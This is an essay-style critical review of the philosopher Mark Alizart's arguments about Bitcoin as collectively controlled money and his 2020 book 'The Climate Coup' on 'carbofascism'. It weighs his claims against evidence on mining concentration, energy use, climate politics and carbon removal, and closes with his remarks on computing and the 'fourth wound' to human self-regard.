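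Alizart told *Página/12* that an economy collects energy and distributes it to its moving parts, and that Marx understood this because he traced value to labour but overlooked information. For Alizart, money is the "index of information in the system", so changing how people make money changes who can act and what knowledge they act on. On this view, banks and states that control access to money also control access to information.

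The idea is sound, though its best-known version is Hayek's. In 1945 he used the example of tin. If a mine closes, the price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less tin, without knowing why it has become scarce. Prices in bitcoin are a poor guide to scarcity, because bitcoin's own value swings so much that a change in price may have nothing to do with tin. The ledger records who paid how much to which address, but not what they bought or whether they needed it. A planner or a cooperative would have to get that information elsewhere.

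### Who controls the making of money?

Alizart adapts Marx's phrase about the means of production and calls on people to take collective control of the means of *monetary* production. Thomas Redshaw, in *Should the left care about blockchain technology?*, a review for the British left-wing magazine *Red Pepper*, explains that communities would build and jointly run institutions that issue their own currency. He called Alizart's arguments "compelling". Polity quoted that word in its publicity but left out his next sentence, in which he complained of "a surprising lack of materialist analysis". Redshaw meant that Alizart ignores the electricity, the labour and the concentration of power among the owners of the best mining hardware. He also wanted real examples. The publicity reproduced by The Portobello Bookshop also quotes the *Marx and Philosophy Review of Books*, but only the words "Creative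 and iconoclastic", which don't show whether the reviewer found the argument convincing.

Redshaw's point about concentration has held up. Miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards, because a small miner alone might wait decades to win a block. In April 2025 the Bitcoin developer known as 0xB10C found that six pools were mining more than 95% of blocks. The largest had about 30%, the share in the second row of the table above. Two or three of the biggest pools acting together would have a majority.

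Members of a pool own their machines, however, and can leave. When the pool GHash.io approached half of Bitcoin's computing power in 2014, some miners withdrew and the pool promised to stay below 40%. But the machines are concentrated too. In a 2025 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which covered about half of the world's Bitcoin mining, the United States accounted for three quarters of the reported activity. This fits Parkin's (2020) argument in *Money code space* that decentralised software depends on centralised companies and equipment.

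Ownership is very unequal as well. By the end of 2025 one American company, Strategy, held about 672,000 bitcoins, more than 3% of all that can ever exist. American exchange-traded funds held roughly another 1.3 million, though on behalf of many investors. Owning bitcoins doesn't give anyone a vote on the ledger, so these figures are better evidence of who has gained from Bitcoin than of who runs it. Such unequal ownership is still a poor result for a currency that Alizart hoped would put money in the hands of workers without capital.

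Even if bitcoins were distributed equally, their fixed supply would limit what Alizart calls collective control of the making of money. In a recession, a community that controlled its money might create some to pay people to build houses. Bitcoin's users can't do this unless they agree to replace the rule that limits the supply, and people who already own bitcoins have a strong reason to refuse.

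### The electricity bill

Bitcoin uses as much power as countries such as Argentina or Sweden, according to Climate One's *Bitcoin Uses a Ton of Energy* (2023). A Cambridge survey estimated its consumption at 138 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.5% of the world's electricity, and found that 52.4% of the power came from renewable or nuclear sources. Greener power reduces emissions, but the consumption is part of Bitcoin's design. Rolf Skar of Greenpeace told Climate One that mining is "almost like converting electricity" into security, since an attacker would have to outspend everyone else.

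Redshaw says that Alizart does not address this, a surprising gap for a writer whose next book was about climate politics. In the *Página/12* interview, Alizart describes energy as something every economy distributes but does not mention how much Bitcoin uses. *Ny Tid* reports his view that information, unlike energy, escapes the second law of thermodynamics. This repeats the confusion about entropy in *Informatique céleste*. Bitcoin is also a strange example, because its miners protect information by turning electricity into heat.

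Other left-wing supporters of blockchains have replied to the criticism. According to Morris's review of *Blockchain Radicals* (2023), its author, Joshua Dávila, argues that many estimates of the energy use rest on bad statistics and that people should direct their anger at the institutions that delayed the move away from fossil fuels. The first point is fair for some early estimates. The second doesn't answer the criticism, because an oil company's guilt doesn't make Bitcoin's energy use worthwhile.

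A better answer is that blockchains can work without mining. In 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, stopped mining and cut its emissions by more than 99%. Users who help confirm payments now deposit coins, and they lose some of the deposit if they cheat. But users who deposit more coins get more weight, so power goes to people who can afford coins, much as Bitcoin gives it to people who can afford machines and electricity. Neither network can give each person one vote, because it can't tell when one person has opened a thousand accounts.

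This matters for cooperative projects, which interest Redshaw and Dávila more than Bitcoin does. Redshaw mentions Holochain, which lets people control their own data, and Pylon, which stores and shares data on energy production and use. Dávila hopes that blockchains will make it cheaper to set up companies that their users own, with shared accounts and decisions. Such a cooperative can give every member an equal vote, but somebody then has to decide who counts as a member. Nakamoto designed Bitcoin to work without anyone in that position.

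## The climate book of 2020 and his public record since

Alizart turned from money to the climate in *Le coup d'État climatique*, which PUF published in February 2020. Polity published the English translation, *The Climate Coup*, in June 2021. The 120-page polemic centers on the claim that some politicians and investors gain from climate disaster, so their failure to prevent it is partly deliberate. Alizart calls this politics carbofascism.

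### What they knew and what they wanted

The first chapter of the French edition is called "So they knew", after a remark by the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Alizart recalls that Russia let millions of hectares of forest burn for weeks in 2019, that the American president was leaving the Paris Agreement and that French deputies turned their backs on the campaigner Greta Thunberg. Large companies had long known how their activities affected the climate, and the American government received what he calls its first official report on the greenhouse effect in 1979. In the English edition, the accusation comes before this evidence, because the chapter is fourth, after "Short the World" and "Reichstag Megafires".

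The evidence that governments and oil companies knew about global warming is stronger than Alizart suggests. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared the oil company Exxon's internal forecasts from 1977 to 2003 with the warming that followed, and found most of them accurate. Alizart is less careful about Brazil, where he says the highest authorities called for people to burn the forest. President Jair Bolsonaro encouraged farming and mining in the Amazon, but ranchers and landowners in the state of Pará organised the "day of fire" in August 2019.

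Alizart then turns from knowledge to motive. He writes that neither capital nor power is suicidal, since both want only to reproduce themselves for ever. He concludes that people who knowingly make the crisis worse must gain from the disaster, which "obliges" everyone else to consider that they are trying to cause it. He says Thunberg briefly raised this possibility at the United Nations, then dropped it because she could not believe that leaders were so evil. Alizart offers it as a hypothesis. The publisher's summary of the English edition is even more cautious, saying only that "we shouldn't exclude the possibility".

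However, knowledge doesn't imply this motive. Suppose a company earns €10 million by burning coal that does €30 million of damage around the world. If its owners bear 1% of the damage, they lose €300,000 and are still €9.7 million better off. They might prefer that the coal did no harm, but they have no financial reason to stop, and thousands of such companies can produce a disaster that none of them wanted. Alizart says short-term thinking is not the only cause, but he doesn't rule out this explanation. It fits his Russian example, in which regional authorities could legally leave remote fires alone when fighting them would cost more than the expected damage.

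His account of who gains is better. He expects many disasters, large and small, spread over time, rather than the end of the world. They would fall mostly on the poor, and some people can profit from them. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, developers in Louisiana made money from reconstruction funds while poor and mostly black tenants lost their homes. He takes this example from the Canadian writer Naomi Klein, but by his account she held that capitalism exploits natural disasters, not that it invents them.

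The chapter title "Short the World" refers to short selling. An investor borrows a share, sells it for €100, buys it back for €60 after the price falls and keeps the €40 difference. Short sellers bet on a fall but don't usually cause it. An investor who bet on flooding and also lobbied against flood defences would fit Alizart's theory much better than the developers in Louisiana do.

### The Reichstag comparison

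Alizart told Silvina Friera (2020) of *Página/12* that hunger and migration will destabilise the world, and that frightened countries will arm themselves, impose curfews and finally suspend elections. He said the leaders responsible can even use environmentalists' language, blaming "capitalism" or "progress" as an excuse to imprison liberals and democrats. He called the great Amazon fires "our Reichstag fires" because, in his account, the Nazis burned the German parliament in 1933 and blamed a communist so that Hitler would not lose the coming election.

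Most historians think the Dutch communist Marinus van der Lubbe, whom police arrested in the building, set the fire alone, though some still suspect the Nazis. Either way, Hitler used the fire the next day to suspend civil liberties. The comparison therefore weakens Alizart's argument, because a government can exploit a fire it did not set. It supports his warning that authoritarian leaders will exploit climate disasters, but not his suspicion that they are causing them for that purpose.

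He also told Friera that leaders had finished with climate denial and would now persuade people that the crisis was fine. He cited the former Australian prime minister Tony Abbott, who had said that climate change was probably doing good (in 2017, not 2018 as Alizart remembered). His prediction has some later support. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report arguing that warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe. But denial continued. Two months later, President Trump told the United Nations that climate change was a "con job".

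The word carbofascism has since spread without Alizart's theory. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz had used it before Alizart, in *Libération* in 2018. The Belgian adult-education organisation CEPAG (2025) calls carbofascism, or fossil fascism, the most widespread tendency among parties on or near the far right, and says that it relies on climate scepticism, though belief is only part of it. This describes what such parties do and say, and people can use the term without accepting that anyone secretly wishes for catastrophe.

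Alizart listed Xi Jinping among the leaders he accused of knowingly making war on ecology. The day after *Página/12* published the interview, Xi announced that China would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060. China is still the largest emitter, but it also makes about four fifths of the world's solar panels, so its companies profit when other countries stop burning coal. Alizart called Joe Biden "literally the last chance for the planet". Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and signed a large climate spending law. Trump left the agreement again after returning to office in 2025. Both men governed the same capitalist economy, so party politics explains the difference between them better than the idea that capital in general needs disaster.

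### ACT UP and the refrigerators

Alizart's model for activists is ACT UP, a group founded in New York in 1987 to demand action on AIDS. As he tells it, earlier activists cared for the sick and waited for governments and laboratories to find a remedy. ACT UP's members realised that the remedy would never come, because the deaths of gay men, sex workers, drug users and Haitians didn't matter to those in power and even suited some politicians. So they went to the laboratories and ministries to force people there to do their jobs. Ny Tid adds that they treated politicians as criminals rather than incompetents, and made them answer for themselves in public. Alizart wants environmentalists to do the same instead of expecting companies to cut emissions voluntarily.

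The history is a little less simple, because American regulators approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, days before ACT UP's first demonstration, which protested its price and the slow testing of other drugs. Members also taught themselves how clinical trials worked, proposed better ones and won seats on research committees. Public accusation got them a hearing, but they needed expertise to make use of it. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996. AIDS activists also had one advantage that climate activists lack, because drug companies could make money from a treatment, whereas the owner of a coal mine loses money when people stop buying coal.

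Still, this is Alizart's most useful comparison, and it doesn't depend on his theory of a coup. A government that ignores deaths because the victims are poor or far away is doing something very wrong, even if it never wanted anyone to die. Alizart himself gave Friera a convincing explanation based on indifference. He said the climate's victims are "invisible", like those of AIDS, because they are old, ill, distant or not white, whereas governments published the Covid curve because people were afraid of falling ill themselves.

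He also argues that telling people to use less carbon is like telling gay men during the AIDS epidemic to abstain from sex, because it makes individuals responsible for what politicians have failed to do. People did not have to give up their refrigerators to save the ozone layer. Older refrigerators contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy ozone. Governments phased these out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and manufacturers switched to other coolants. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

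Ny Tid objects that ozone loss and global warming are extremely different problems, and that if simple technical solutions to warming existed, people would have had them long ago. The second point is hasty, because the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s and many governments were still slow to use them. But the problems do differ in scale, since CFCs were a small group of chemicals whose makers could sell the substitutes, while coal, oil and gas supply about four fifths of the world's energy.

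Alizart emphasises removing carbon dioxide already emitted, but the comparison also points to a different kind of technology. New refrigerators stopped the release of CFCs, and nobody had to remove the old gas from the upper atmosphere. The climate equivalents would be solar power, heat pumps and electric cars.

### The green army and carbon removal

Alizart wants governments to declare a state of ecological emergency and wants a "green army" modelled on the Red Army that Leon Trotsky built after the Russian Revolution. He says environmentalists must come to terms with their movement's pacifist roots. These proposals conflict with the rest of the book. If the danger is that leaders will use climate disasters to rule by emergency powers, declaring an ecological emergency gives them those powers. Alizart would need to say who could end the emergency and how.

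Alizart accepts that people will have to intervene in the climate on a large scale, but rejects the best-known proposal, spreading sulphur high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Ny Tid agrees with him, but denies that everyone does. Alizart prefers genetically modified plants and machines that clean the air with algae, and considers planting forests far too small a measure. The reviewer finds him uncritical of these machines and complains that he leaves out kelp plantations, which the reviewer considers promising.

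To pay for carbon removal, Alizart would have companies trade in negative emissions instead of emission quotas. In a quota system, a government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit. A factory that emits 1,000 tonnes less than its permits allow can sell the spare permits to another factory. In a market for negative emissions, somebody removes 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, stores it and sells a credit. But if the buyer uses the credit to justify emitting another 1,000 tonnes, the removal and the new emissions cancel out. Quotas have also achieved more than Alizart's preference suggests. Emissions from the power plants and factories in the European Union's quota system fell by about half between 2005 and 2024.

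Ny Tid's strongest objection is that technical carbon capture is still so insignificant that much of it borders on bluff and helps oil companies look greener than they are. The figures support this. According to the 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, an international scientific assessment, newer methods removed about 1.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year. Fossil fuels released about 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, so a year of this removal offsets about 18 minutes of emissions. Older methods removed about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, more than 99.9% of the total, mainly through planting and restoring forests, the measure Alizart dismisses.

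Carbon removal has progressed slowly since he wrote. In 2024, the Swiss company Climeworks opened Mammoth, a plant in Iceland designed to capture up to 36,000 tonnes a year. The Icelandic newspaper *Heimildin* reported in May 2025 that the plant had captured about 105 tonnes in its first ten months. Carbon removal may be needed later for emissions that are very hard to avoid, such as those from farming and flying, but it is still no substitute for cutting emissions.

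Ny Tid's reviewer also fears that declaring enemies inside the climate movement will deepen its conflicts, especially when so little is obvious. Alizart had told Friera that much of the left was too old, prosperous and settled to feel threatened, and compared it to the German left facing Nazism in 1933. That comparison supports the reviewer's concern, because German communists had spent years calling the Social Democrats "social fascists". Trotsky, from whom Alizart takes the idea of a united front, urged the communists to stop and join the Social Democrats in fighting Hitler. A climate front would likewise have to include people who distrust carbon capture.

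The book ends with Georges Bataille, the French writer who argued in *The Accursed Share* (1949) that the sun gives living things more energy than they need to survive, so societies must spend the surplus on growth, luxury or war. Alizart finds in this idea a "cosmic communism" that avoids the failures of both capitalism and the Soviet system. He told Friera that its modern form is ecosocialism, in which people manage the economy as a flow of energy, and called it the only shield against carbofascism. Physics applies more directly here than in his books on computing and Bitcoin, because the climate is a system of energy flows. Physics can show how much carbon people can still burn for a given amount of warming, but it can't determine who should be allowed to burn it.

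Ny Tid praised the book's fighting spirit despite these objections. The British philosopher Rupert Read, whose endorsement Polity used, called it a "non-fiction novella" and said everyone, including himself, would find much to disagree with in it.

### Since 2021

Alizart's latest confirmed book is *The Climate Coup*. Its biographical note describes him only as a writer and philosopher living in Paris. It is unclear whether he has since published another book, worked on an exhibition or held a post.

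The same is true of AI. His known remarks on thinking machines date from 2017. In a passage of *Informatique céleste* that Quadern de les Idees quotes, he wrote that Spirit seeks a form that escapes death, and finds it in language stored outside the body. In his account, computers enlarge this memory, bring people into closer contact and turn the world of symbols into a virtual world. This describes the internet well but chatbots less well, because they also write sentences of their own.

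In 1917 Sigmund Freud wrote that science had wounded human self-regard three times: Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that people do not control their own minds. Other writers have compared thinking machines with these earlier blows, but it is unclear whether Alizart ever called them a fourth wound. His closest known remark is his complaint to Zérodeux that philosophers shy away from computing just when it could remove humans from the centre of the world.

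*Informatique céleste*, by contrast, elevates humanity more than it humbles it. "There is nothing above man," Alizart writes in a passage quoted by Quadern de les Idees, and Sébastien Bauer understands him to mean that the universe reaches its goal through the tools humans make. Bauer also reads him as predicting that people will one day become a collective God, with a mind partly natural and partly artificial.

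The idea of a fourth wound is older than Alizart's books. The American historian Bruce Mazlish added the machine to Freud's list in his 1967 essay "The Fourth Discontinuity". In *When Species Meet* (2008), a book largely about dogs, the American theorist of science Donna Haraway wrote of a fourth, "informatic or cyborgian" wound.
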